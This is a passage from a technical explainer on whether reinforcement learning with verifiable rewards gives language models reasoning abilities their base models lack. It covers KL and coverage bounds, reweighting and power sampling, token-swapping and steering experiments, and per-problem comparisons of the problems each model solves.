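Perplexity alone almost never guarantees a KL divergence small enough for the bound to be useful. Entropy is never negative, so the KL divergence can't exceed the total log-loss. For responses of 1,000 tokens, a perplexity of 1.22 guarantees only that the divergence is below about 200 nats. Guaranteeing that it is below about 5 nats would require a perplexity of 1.005, far lower than the values in the experiments described above. Scoring the same responses with the RL model would give the log-ratios directly, which are much more informative.

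### Coverage

The KL divergence is an average, so a few extreme responses can dominate it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, therefore look at the whole distribution of the ratios. Their coverage profile is the share of responses for which the ratio reaches some number $N$:

$$\text{Cov}_N = \Pr_{Y \sim P_{\text{RL}}}\left[\frac{P_{\text{RL}}(Y)}{P_{\text{base}}(Y)} \geq N\right]$$

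They define it for the pretraining data distribution and the model pretrained on that data, but the definition works for any two distributions, including those of an RL model and its base model. A lower value means better coverage.

Suppose that 90% of the RL model's responses have the same probability under both models, and the other 10% are $e^{1000}$ times less probable under the base model. The average log-ratio is 100 nats, so the KL bound is useless. But only 10% of the responses are at least twice as probable under the RL model as under the base model. If the RL model uses a strategy 90% of the time, the remaining responses must account for at least 80 of those 90 percentage points. The base model gives these responses at least half as much probability, so it uses the strategy at least 40% of the time. In general, $q \geq (p - \text{Cov}_N)/N$, where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities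 that the RL model and the base model use the strategy, and $\text{Cov}_N$ is the fraction of the RL model's responses that are at least $N$ times as probable under it as under the base model.

Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ sampling, which draws $N$ responses and keeps the best one. They also derive a cruder rule from the KL divergence, which is that reducing the failure rate to about $\varepsilon$ takes about $\exp(\text{KL}/\varepsilon)$ responses. Sequence-level KL divergence generally grows with length, so under this rule the number of responses needed grows exponentially with response length.

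Their experiments show that this prediction can be much too pessimistic. When they trained models on graph-reasoning problems of different lengths, the final KL divergence grew linearly with length, but coverage did not get worse. Coverage also predicted pass@$N$ better than KL divergence did when $N$ was large, and it sometimes deteriorated during training while KL divergence kept improving. The models were small and trained for one task, so we can't infer from these experiments how coverage behaves in RLVR. But they show that average log-loss can rank models wrongly when we want to know what many samples will contain.

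Coverage of the RL model's exact responses still depends on style, so a base model that uses the same strategy in different words can solve a problem despite poor coverage of those responses. The necessity result therefore can't apply separately to every problem with a correct final answer. But if most of the RL model's correct responses have modest ratios, the base model can produce those solutions in a realistic number of attempts. Chen and colleagues note that nobody can calculate coverage of pretraining data exactly, because the data's true distribution is unknown. Both probabilities are available, however, for an open RL model and its base model.

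### What "within the distribution" can mean

Every possible text has some probability under the base model, because the softmax function that produces its token probabilities never gives exactly zero. All of the RL model's responses are therefore literally in the base model's distribution. The claim that they are in the distribution can be tested only if it specifies a minimum probability.

Wu and colleagues apply the threshold to a whole problem, which they call accessible if the probability that one response passes the check exceeds some $\varepsilon$. This avoids the difficulty with individual responses because it adds up the probabilities of all the correct ones. But the definition doesn't distinguish between strategies, so a problem can be accessible to both models even if they solve it by different methods.

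In many cases the conclusion depends on the choice of $\varepsilon$, just as it depends on the sampling budget for pass@k. At a success rate of 0.001, 1,024 attempts have a 64% chance of including a correct response, and eight attempts have less than a 1% chance. If no attempt succeeds, the success rate may still be above zero, and the result only gives an upper confidence limit on it. Sampling with a top-p cutoff can also exclude responses that are possible under the distribution used for scoring.

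### How far reweighting alone can go

A model can improve enormously without gaining any response that it lacked. Many RLVR methods subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. With reward $r(y)$ and penalty weight $\lambda$, the objective for one problem is

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y \sim P}\left[r(Y)\right] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_{\text{base}})$$

If we could choose any distribution $P$, the best choice would be

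$$P^*(y) = \frac{P_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, solve this formula for $r(y)$ and substitute the result into the objective. The objective becomes $\lambda\log Z - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P^*)$. Only the second term depends on $P$, and it is zero when $P = P^*$ and negative otherwise.

With a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for any other, the formula multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\lambda}$. If the base model's success rate is $c$, the new rate is

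$$\frac{c\,e^{1/\lambda}}{1-c+c\,e^{1/\lambda}}$$

At $\lambda = 0.1$ the odds grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000:

| Base model's success rate | After reweighting |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.96 |
| 0.000001 | 0.022 |
| 0.000000001 | 0.000022 |

A user who tries each model once on the first problem would almost certainly get a wrong answer from the base model and a correct one from the updated model. But the update multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so the mix of strategies among correct responses doesn't change. Wu and colleagues prove that, for the same reason, pass@k can't fall at any $k$ under this ideal update.

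Raising the success rate from 0.001 to 0.96 in this way takes a KL divergence of only 6.4 nats for the whole response. Even perfect accuracy would take only $\ln(1/0.001)$, or 6.9 nats. If the measured divergence on such a problem were 100 nats, reweighting by correctness could account for only a small part of it. The rest would have to come from other changes, such as different wording, different lengths or a preference for some correct solutions over others.

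Reweighting can raise a model's entropy as well as lower it. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a model gives 90% of its probability to a wrong response and 10% to a correct one. Multiplying the odds of success by nine makes the two responses equally likely and raises the entropy from 0.325 to 0.693 nats. ProRL's higher token entropy is therefore not by itself evidence that training added anything new.

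### Why training departs from the ideal

Real training changes the parameters of one network, and those parameters affect every problem, so we can't choose the distribution freely for each one. An update that helps with one problem can make correct responses to another less likely. It can also spread a useful step to problems where the base model would hardly ever have found it, an effect that the formula for a single problem leaves out.

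Sampling also limits training. The ideal formula uses the probabilities of all possible responses, including those that no training run will ever sample, but GRPO learns only from the responses it samples. At a success rate of 0.001, more than 99% of groups of eight responses contain no correct one and so give GRPO no signal.

Many recipes also drop the penalty, as Yue and colleagues did in their comparison of RL algorithms. Nothing in the objective then preserves the base model's mix of strategies, because any distribution that produces only correct responses gets the maximum reward, even if it repeats a single solution. When Yue and colleagues restored a penalty with a weight of 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 was much lower. The ideal update could not push pass@128 below the base model's value, so the penalty evidently doesn't make practical training behave like the formula.

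ProRL periodically replaces the reference model in the penalty with a more recent version of the RL model. If each round followed the formula exactly with $\lambda = 0.1$, the odds would grow by a factor of $e^{10}$ every time. A success rate of one in a million would reach about 2% after one round and 99.8% after two. Every response would still literally come from the base model's distribution, but few people would say that the base model could solve the problem.

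### Sharpening towards likely responses

Reweighting by reward favors responses that pass the check. RLVR might instead mostly favor responses that are already likely under the base model, as Nguyen and colleagues concluded. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) developed a theory of this second process, which they call sharpening. The model scores its own responses, for example by their log-probability, and training moves it towards the highest-scoring ones without any outside check. This can raise accuracy when likely responses also tend to be correct. On the MATH benchmark, correct responses from Phi3.5-Mini had noticeably higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones.

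In the theory, the number of samples needed depends on the probability of the best-scoring response. For each problem, Huang and colleagues divide one by the base model's probability for its most likely response. They then average over problems and call the result the coverage coefficient. If that probability is 0.1 on one problem and 0.001 on another, the coefficient is the average of 10 and 1,000, or 505, and nearly all of it comes from the harder problem. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns only by sampling the base model and reading its likelihoods needs a number of samples that grows with this coefficient.

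In their theory, online reinforcement learning can avoid that limit. It samples from a model that changes as it learns, and their version adds a bonus for exploring. The number of samples needed then depends on the structure of the model class instead of the base model's coverage, so in theory RL might reach responses that are too rare to sample from the base model. This is weak evidence about existing RL models, because ordinary GRPO has no such bonus and the proof assumes a favorable structure that nobody has shown language models to have.

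Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested how much sharpening can achieve without any training. They sampled from the base model's power distribution, which is formed by raising the probability of each whole response to a power $\alpha$ and rescaling. Lowering the temperature instead sharpens one token at a time. Suppose one opening leads to a single response with probability 0.4, and another leads to three responses with probability 0.2 each. With $\alpha = 2$, sampling from the power distribution produces the first opening 57% of the time, because $0.4^2$ exceeds $3 \times 0.2^2$. Sampling at the corresponding temperature of 0.5 produces it only 31% of the time, because the three probabilities are added before they are squared, and $0.4^2$ is less than $0.6^2$.

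Exact sampling from this distribution is impractical, so Karan and Du repeatedly regenerated parts of a response and used the base model's likelihoods to decide whether to keep each change. With $\alpha = 4$, this took about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. These are the single-attempt accuracies, in percent, with HumanEval as a test of programming:

| Method | MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval, Qwen2.5-7B |
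|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 49.8 | 32.9 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 62.8 | 52.4 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 70.6 | 62.2 |
| GRPO, trained on MATH | 78.5 | 74.0 | 56.1 |

On MATH500, power sampling recovers about 86% of GRPO's gain for both models, and low temperature alone recovers more than half. This is better evidence than perplexity that the base model can solve these problems, because the base model generates the solutions itself. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) find that the power distribution differs from the base model mainly at a small fraction of points, where the base model is unsure what to write next. If GRPO works similarly, many of its gains come from more consistently making choices that the base model already makes some of the time.

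Similar accuracy doesn't show that GRPO and power sampling use the same strategies or solve the same problems. Sharpening by likelihood fails where the base model gives a wrong response a higher probability than the correct one. If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the power distribution with $\alpha = 4$ reduces the success rate to 0.4%, while reweighting by reward with $\lambda = 0.1$ raises it above 99.9%. Accuracy on such problems would distinguish the two processes much better than average accuracy does.

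## Finding the tokens where the two models differ

To find where RL training changed a model's predictions, researchers give the base and RL-trained models the same text and compare their next-token distributions at every position. Perplexity and accuracy can't locate these changes because each reduces a whole response to one number. Researchers can then swap tokens between the models during generation to see which differences produce the gain in accuracy.

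### Comparing the models at every position

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, compared Qwen2.5-32B with two RL models that started from it. One comes from the SimpleRL-Zoo project. The other comes from DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the penalty for moving away from the base model and allows larger increases in a token's probability. They sampled 32 responses to each AIME 2024 problem from each RL model and gave the same text to the base model. Their measure of the difference between two next-token distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

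$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and $\ln 2$, about 0.69, if they have no token in common. If one model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 and the other gives them 0.25 and 0.75, the divergence is 0.13.

The divergence was near zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. Part of this agreement comes from the method, because Meng and colleagues sampled with a top-p cutoff of 0.7 and compared the distributions after applying it. A token with probability 0.72 under the base model and 0.99 under the RL model therefore counts as perfect agreement. They repeated the comparison without the cutoff and still found little change at most positions. Supervised fine-tuning of the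 same base model on 42,000 responses from a DeepSeek-R1 dataset changed far more positions, so further training doesn't always leave most of the distribution unchanged.

The differences are largest on average near the start of a response, with a smaller rise near the end, where the models format the answer and stop. Wang and colleagues had already argued in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) that much of RL's gain comes from the minority of tokens where the model is most uncertain. Consistent with this, SimpleRL mostly changed positions where the base model had high entropy, but DAPO also changed many where it was confident.

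Meng and colleagues then looked at the positions where the divergence exceeded 0.1. The RL model and the base model had the same top token at about 30% of these positions. The RL model's top token was among the base model's top three at more than 90% of them for SimpleRL and more than 80% for DAPO. Only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens at these positions had a probability below 0.01 under the base model, and almost none of SimpleRL's did.

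This supports claim (b), that the RL model's responses are probable under the base model, more directly than perplexity does, because perplexity is an average and can be low even if a few tokens are improbable. But each probability is still conditional on everything the RL model has already written, and 5% can be many tokens in a long response. With the same threshold of 0.1, Meng and colleagues intervened at about 326 positions per response when they used the DAPO model to guide the base model on AIME 2025. If 5% of those positions needed a token with a probability below 0.01, each response would contain about 16 such tokens, and the base model would practically never choose them all. Many of them may affect only the wording. However, Meng and colleagues caution that these rare cases may matter for better reasoning, and point out that the stronger RL model has more of them.

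### Swapping tokens during generation

To test whether these positions matter, Meng and colleagues let the base model write a response and measured the divergence at every step. Wherever it exceeded a threshold, they sampled the next token from the RL model instead. They also did the reverse, putting base-model tokens into the RL model's responses. The table shows how many swaps it took to reach the other model's accuracy on AIME 2024, not counting swaps that left the token unchanged.

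| RL model | Swap | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | RL tokens into base text | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2 → above 25 |
| SimpleRL | base tokens into RL text | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5 → below 8.3 |
| DAPO | RL tokens into base text | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2 → above 44 |
| DAPO | base tokens into RL text | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8 → below 8.5 |

On AIME 2025, swapping in 13 tokens from SimpleRL raised the base model's accuracy from 5.3% to above 14%, slightly more than SimpleRL's own 12.7%. Accuracy changed gradually with the number of swaps in either direction, so the gain doesn't depend on a single token. Many of the swapped tokens look interchangeable to a human reader, yet they lead to different continuations.

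The informative result is how few swaps it took to recover the RL model's accuracy, since some threshold is guaranteed to recover it. If the threshold were zero, every token would come from the RL model's distribution, either because of a swap or because the two distributions were identical.

A small number of swaps can still help a lot, because the RL model reads everything written so far and chooses both where to intervene and what to write. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which takes about 10 bits to specify, and 38 choices between two tokens can carry 38 bits. There is no sign that the RL model passes on answers this way, but the token count alone can't show that the base model did most of the reasoning. The experiment also doesn't show that the base model would make these choices unaided. 38 moderately unlikely choices would almost never occur together, though the base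 model might solve the problem without matching every one.

### Borrowing only the RL model's top token

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a simpler rule and tested what the borrowed tokens contribute. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base directly with GRPO and compared the base and trained models on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 samples per problem and a limit of 8,192 tokens. Before training, they removed any AIME 2022 and 2023 problems from the training data.

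Under their rule, both models read the text so far at every step. If their top tokens differ, the response gets the RL model's top token. If the top tokens are the same, the base model samples the next token at temperature 0.6. These are the results in percent, along with several other interventions on the base model:

| Method | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00 | 30.00 |
| Start with "Alright" | 13.23 | 35.00 |
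| Start with "Alright, I" | 11.61 | 35.00 |
| Start with "Alright", then use the base model's top token wherever the top tokens differ | 14.74 | 36.67 |
| Insert "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.48 | 20.83 |
| Use the RL model's top token wherever the top tokens differ | 18.44 | 43.33 |
| RL model | 19.32 | 40.00 |

Token replacement takes about 4% of tokens from the RL model and recovers 90.5% of the gain in pass@1 (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, it recovers all of the gain for this pair, 89% for the pair based on Qwen3-8B, and 87% for the pair based on Llama-3.2-3B.

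Here too, high recovery follows partly from the rule itself. If the base model always took its top token where the models agree, the result would be exactly what the RL model writes when it always takes its own top token. Random sampling at the other 96% of positions evidently does little damage, but we shouldn't credit those tokens to the base model alone, because it writes them after a prefix that the RL model has already shaped. Token replacement also nearly doubles the average length of the base model's responses, from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, while the RL model averages 6,504.

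### The opening word and the later choices

All 1,920 responses written with token replacement begin with "Alright", the RL model's usual opening. Zhang and colleagues therefore made the base model start with that word and write the rest on its own. This alone recovered 35% of the RL gain.

That figure is imprecise. Adding one more piece of the same opening, "Alright, I", cut the recovery to about 17%, and the base model's pass@1 varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% across runs. Some of the benefit may also come from avoiding bad starts, since the base model often begins by calculating immediately or by continuing the chat template, the fixed text that marks the turns of a conversation. Still, the result is useful evidence that the base model can produce more of these solutions after a small change to its starting point. The researchers needed the RL model to find the word, but it supplies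 no further tokens.

After the same opening, the RL model's later choices add 5.2 percentage points to accuracy, or 56% of the gain. These choices do more than make the base model less random. When Zhang and colleagues instead used the base model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differed, accuracy rose by only 1.5 points over the opening alone.

The base model is usually uncertain at the positions where the two models differ most. Zhang and colleagues scored base-model responses with both models and marked the 10% of positions with the largest KL divergence. A randomly chosen marked position had higher entropy under the base model than a randomly chosen unmarked one about 95% of the time. So the RL model is needed more for choosing the token at these positions than for finding them.

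The researchers examined 38 correct responses to 19 problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. These responses contained 9,099 replacements that changed the text, or about 240 per response. About three quarters were ordinary changes of wording, and fewer than 3% were openings, pauses such as "Wait", or the prefix "Re", as in "Recheck". In one response, the RL model's "Wait" follows the total 404 + 405 = 809 and begins a check for double-counting. We can't tell from the counts which replacements made the responses correct, because the researchers didn't undo them one at a time.

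Inserting "Wait" by fixed rules, without the RL model, lowered accuracy. One rule added it when the base model wrote a section header just after a formula, and pass@1 fell to 4.48%. Another inserted it whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens, and pass@1 fell to 6.25%. Under this second rule, all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong, even though the RL model itself uses "Wait" about 5.7 times per response. The benefit therefore depends on where the word appears or on the other changes around it. A better test would keep only the "Wait" replacements that the RL model chose and compare them with equally frequent insertions elsewhere. Token swapping can't show where such reflective habits come from.

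### More problems solved with 256 attempts

Token replacement also solved more problems than the RL model when both had many attempts. Zhang and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with 512 samples per problem from each original model and 256 with token replacement. They included a mixture that uses the RL model for 92% of attempts and the base model for the rest, so that its pass@1 is about the same as that of token replacement.

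| Method | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.26 | 31.02 | 61.64 |
| RL model | 19.77 | 39.41 | 61.40 |
| Mixture of whole responses | 19.00 | 38.78 | 61.45 |
| Token replacement | 18.98 | 41.69 | 67.50 |

The base and RL models reproduce the crossover that Yue and colleagues reported. Token replacement increases the number of problems solved to 81 of 120. It leads the RL model by 6.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 11.0. It leads the base model by nearly as much, but that interval just includes zero. The pattern is the same for Qwen3-8B, where token replacement reaches 72.5%, the RL model 66.8% and the base model 68.3%.

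One plausible explanation is that the RL model's attempts vary too little. In 16 attempts at a problem, the base model produced an average of 15.6 different openings, defined as the first 300 characters, while token replacement produced 9.7 and the RL model 3.2. The RL model may have learned choices that help on more problems than it solves, but miss some of those problems because it keeps making the same choices. Raising or lowering its temperature didn't close the gap, although Zhang and colleagues tried only 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. They don't claim to have shown that variety causes the difference.

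This complicates the argument from pass@k, because the RL model's own score at 256 attempts doesn't measure everything its training added. But Zhang and colleagues warn that the result doesn't show that RL creates reasoning paths the base model lacks. Token replacement combines two models, and no finite number of attempts can reveal every path that either model can produce. The comparison also gives each method the same number of attempts but not the same compute, since token replacement runs both models for every token.

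### Power sampling uses no RL model

Token swapping shows what the base model does with the RL model's help. Power sampling removes that help, so it gives cleaner evidence about what the base model already makes likely. Karan and Du sample from the power distribution introduced earlier, usually with $\alpha = 4$. Its next-token probabilities are

$$P_\alpha(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \propto P(y_t \mid y_{<t})^{\alpha} \sum_{y_{>t}} P(y_{>t} \mid y_{\leq t})^{\alpha}$$

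where $y_{<t}$ is the text so far and $y_{>t}$ is a possible continuation (the problem is left out of the notation). The part before the sum is ordinary low-temperature sampling. The sum favors tokens that lead to a few very likely continuations. With $\alpha = 4$, a token with one certain continuation gets a factor of 1, and a token with ten equally likely continuations gets a factor of only 0.001.

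To regenerate parts of a response, Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the relative probabilities of two candidate responses:

1. Extend the response by a block of 192 tokens, sampling from the base model at temperature 0.25.
2. Pick a random position in the response so far and regenerate everything after it.
3. Accept the new version, or keep the old one, with a probability that depends on how likely each is.
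4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then add the next block.

With their settings, the acceptance probability simplifies to

$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{\prod_t Z_t^{\text{new}}}{\prod_t Z_t^{\text{old}}}\right), \qquad Z_t = \sum_v P(v \mid y_{<t})^{4}$$

where the products run over the regenerated positions and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. If the base model gives one token a probability of 0.99, $Z_t$ is about 0.96. If it is torn equally between two tokens, $Z_t$ is 0.125. The sampler therefore favors continuations along which the base model is rarely unsure.

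Karan and Du also tested power sampling on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 27.8% to 38.9%, close to GRPO's 39.9%. They also report that power sampling beat GRPO by a large margin on Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, an instruction-tuned model. But GRPO had barely improved that model on MATH500 (from 40.0% to 40.6%) and had made it worse at programming, so this win is weak evidence about what successful RL training does.

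Their histogram, which bears directly on claim (b), shows the average log-probability per token that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gives to responses to the MATH500 problems. Power sampling produces more likely responses than ordinary sampling, and the GRPO model's responses cluster even more tightly at the highest peak. This repeats Yue and colleagues' finding on 500 problems instead of two, but it has the same weakness, since a per-token average can hide a few improbable tokens.

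### Power sampling fails on AIME

Zhang and colleagues ran the same sampler on harder problems. The table gives pass@1 in percent. "Greedy" means that the base model always picks its most likely token.

| Test and base model | Greedy | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | RL model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 71.8 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 74.6 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 89.3 |
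| AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

Power sampling helps a little on MATH-500 and gives no consistent gain on AIME. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so differences of a few points between the base-model methods mean little, but the RL model scores higher in every row.

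Even on MATH-500, power sampling recovers less than 20% of the RL gain for these two models, against about 86% in Karan and Du's experiments. Much of the disagreement comes from the baseline, because Zhang and colleagues' ordinary sampling already uses temperature 0.6. If we measure Karan and Du's gains from their low-temperature results, power sampling recovers 61% and 70% for their two Qwen models. Zhang and colleagues' RL model has probably also changed more from its base model. It writes twice as much as its base model on AIME, while Karan and Du's GRPO version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes about as much as its base model on MATH-500 (671 tokens against 600).

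The sampler may also have failed. Zhang and colleagues kept the original 16 blocks and ten steps per block but allowed responses of up to 8,192 tokens. If they divided that limit evenly, each block had 512 tokens instead of 192, and Karan and Du note that larger blocks need more steps. The share of AIME responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. We might expect repetition from a method that favors high-probability text, because a model gives the next token a very high probability when it is repeating itself.

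Better samplers could help separate these explanations. *Power-SMC* (2026) targets the same distribution as the original sampler but runs 7 to 40 times faster. It matches or beats the original in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, though none of the benchmarks is AIME. Guo and colleagues credit Ji and colleagues (2026) with another method, which approximates the next-token formula from trial continuations and avoids the repeated regeneration.

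Qwen3-4B-Base solves 61.6% of the 120 AIME problems within 256 attempts, so a lack of correct solutions doesn't explain the failure on AIME. The failure suggests that the base model's most likely responses to hard problems are often wrong, so favoring likely responses can't replace a reward for correct ones. Claim (b) therefore has good support on MATH500 but much weaker support on AIME. Computing the probability of the RL model's correct AIME responses under the base model would show whether they are likely responses that the sampler missed.

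### Steering the base model's internal activations

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) changed the base model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction, instead of borrowing tokens. They call a model with extra training in reasoning a thinking model. For each of nine pairs of base and thinking models, they used a small neural network to sort the thinking model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories based on that model's activations. The categories correspond to kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result.

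They then trained one vector per category. Adding it to the base model's activations should make the base model predict the token the thinking model would choose. During generation, both models read the same text. Where their next tokens differ, the researchers use the thinking model's activations to select a category and add its vector to the base model, which still writes the token.

For the four pairs trained with RL alone, steering closed about 76% of the gap on average across three mathematics tests, compared with about 11% for the four distilled models. The contrast also holds between models of equal size. At 32 billion parameters, steering closed between 49% and 94% of the gap for the RL model, depending on the test, and between 13% and 32% for the distilled one. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps that the base model can already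 perform, while distillation teaches new ones, but they acknowledge that their vectors may just be worse at capturing what distillation changes.

The average of 76% includes some easy cases. For the two larger RL pairs (7 and 32 billion parameters), recovery on the two harder tests was only about 52%. Some of the gap may also have little to do with reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter base model scored slightly lower than the 7-billion-parameter one on both GSM8K (69.5% against 71.5%) and MATH500 (61.1% against 63.9%). It is unlikely to be worse at mathematics, so the prompt or generation method probably lowered its scores, and steering may have partly corrected that.

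Steering affected only 5% to 12% of tokens in the RL pairs. Venhoff and colleagues argue that so few interventions can't carry enough information to produce the right answers by themselves. The count alone doesn't prove this, since ten choices among five categories can carry 23 bits. Their control experiments are more convincing. In the two RL pairs they checked, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap, choosing categories at random recovered 20% to 28%, and using random vectors made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

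The thinking model supplies the categories and the training targets for the vectors, and during generation it determines when to steer and in which direction. The result is good evidence that a small amount of steering can make the base model carry out many of the RL model's reasoning steps. It is only indirect evidence for claim (b), because that claim is about the base model's unsteered probabilities, and adding a vector changes them.

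## Matching the solved problems one by one

Claim (a) is that the base model can solve the problems that the RL model solves. Pass@k can't establish this by itself, because it measures how many problems each model solves but not which ones. Researchers therefore compare the two models' results problem by problem.

### Sorting problems into four groups

The researchers give the base model and the RL model the same problems and draw the same number of responses from each, with the same temperature, top-p cutoff and token limit. They check all the responses with the same checker. Each problem falls into one of four groups: solved by both models (shared), solved only by the RL model (RL-only), solved only by the base model (base-only), or solved by neither.

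We can learn little about these groups from the totals alone. If two models solve $a$ and $b$ of $n$ problems, the number they both solve can be anything from $a+b-n$ (or zero, if that is negative) to the smaller of $a$ and $b$. Wu and colleagues report that, on a set of 50 typo-correction problems, AceReason-7B and the distilled model it started from each solve 12, but only 10 of these are the same. After RL training, the model solves two problems it didn't solve before and fails two it did, so its score stays at 24%.

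The sampling budget can change which problems count as RL-only. On the dice problems in Reasoning Gym, ProRL solves every problem within 32 attempts. With 1,024 attempts the base model solves 48% of them, so the other 52% are RL-only. With 8,192 attempts it solves them all, so none are RL-only.

### The problems in Yue and colleagues' lists

Yue and colleagues sorted the problems of two mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-7B and its SimpleRL-Zoo version, with 1,024 responses per problem on AIME24 and 128 on MATH500. They also published the numbers of the solved problems for AIME24 and for one stretch of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, problems 400 to 450. The programming comparison is between Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, which is instruction-tuned, and the RL model Coder-R1. These are the counts:

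| | AIME24 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench 400–450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 19 | 462 | 19 |
| Base-only | 4 | 18 | 4 |
| RL-only | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Neither | 7 | 15 | 27 |

On AIME24, the base model solves 23 of the 30 problems and the RL model solves 19, all of them among the 23. With those totals, the overlap could have been as low as 12. On the LiveCodeBench range, the base model solves 23 problems and the RL model, Coder-R1, solves 20. Coder-R1 solves problem 430, which the base model does not, but fails problems 409, 432, 436 and 448, which the base model solves. Yue and colleagues call the RL model's solved problems "nearly a subset" of the base model's, which is a fair description of all three columns.

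Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, summarizes Yue and colleagues' RL-only share as 0 to 1% on the two mathematics benchmarks, which matches the original figures of 0% for AIME24 and 1.0% for MATH500. Yue and colleagues add that the base model solves all of the roughly five RL-only problems on MATH500 when it gets 1,024 attempts. They don't report the same test for the RL model, which might also have solved some of the 18 base-only problems with more attempts, so the fair comparison is still 5 against 18 at 128 attempts each.

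### How accuracy shifts from problem to problem

A solved set includes a problem whether the model gets it right once in 128 attempts or every time. So Yue and colleagues also computed the share of correct responses for each problem and plotted histograms of how many problems fall at each level of accuracy. On Minerva, RLVR moved many problems close to an accuracy of 1.0 and left fewer at low values such as 0.1 and 0.2, but it also increased the number at exactly 0.

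Average accuracy can rise a lot even when the RL model can solve fewer problems than its base model. Suppose a base model has accuracies of 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.02 on four problems, and the RL model has 0.95, 0.9, 0.6 and 0. The average more than doubles, from 0.28 to 0.61, but the number of problems the model can solve falls from four to three.

The losses may come partly from GRPO's small groups of sampled responses, which give no training signal when none of the responses is correct. Yang cites Zhou (2026), which traces lost coverage to hard problems whose rare correct responses do not appear in such groups.

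The histograms also make Yue and colleagues' explanation of the pass@1 gain more precise. The gain came from problems that the base model already solved some of the time. If RLVR had mainly taught the model to solve new problems, the bar at 0 would have shrunk.

### Counts at larger sampling budgets

Wu and colleagues applied the four-way comparison to many more problems and drew far more responses. For mathematics they used 8,192 responses per problem for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and 4,096 for those with 14 billion. On most other tests, which cover science, programming, logic and factual questions, they used 2,048 and 1,024. They define three rates:

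$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{shared}}{\text{shared} + \text{base-only}}, \qquad \text{discovery} = \frac{\text{RL-only}}{\text{shared} + \text{RL-only}}$$

$$\text{net change} = \frac{\text{RL-only} - \text{base-only}}{\text{shared} + \text{RL-only} + \text{base-only}}$$

Retention is the share of the base model's solved problems that the RL model still solves. Discovery is the share of the RL model's solved problems that the base model doesn't solve. Net change is the number of problems gained minus the number lost, divided by the number that at least one of the models solves.

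For ProRL-1.5B-v2, a second released version of ProRL, the counts are 2,388 shared, 48 RL-only, 175 base-only and 793 solved by neither. Retention is 2,388/2,563, or 93.2%. Discovery is 48/2,436, or 2.0%. Net change is (48 − 175)/2,611, or −4.9%. So the RL model loses between three and four problems for each one it gains. These are the results for all the language models in the comparison, with the rates in percent:

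| RL model | Shared | RL-only | Base-only | Neither | Retention | Discovery | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 | 93.6 | 1.5 | −4.9 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 | 93.2 | 2.0 | −4.9 |
| AceReason-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 | 98.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 | 96.9 | 1.0 | −2.1 |
| AceReason-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 | 99.1 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
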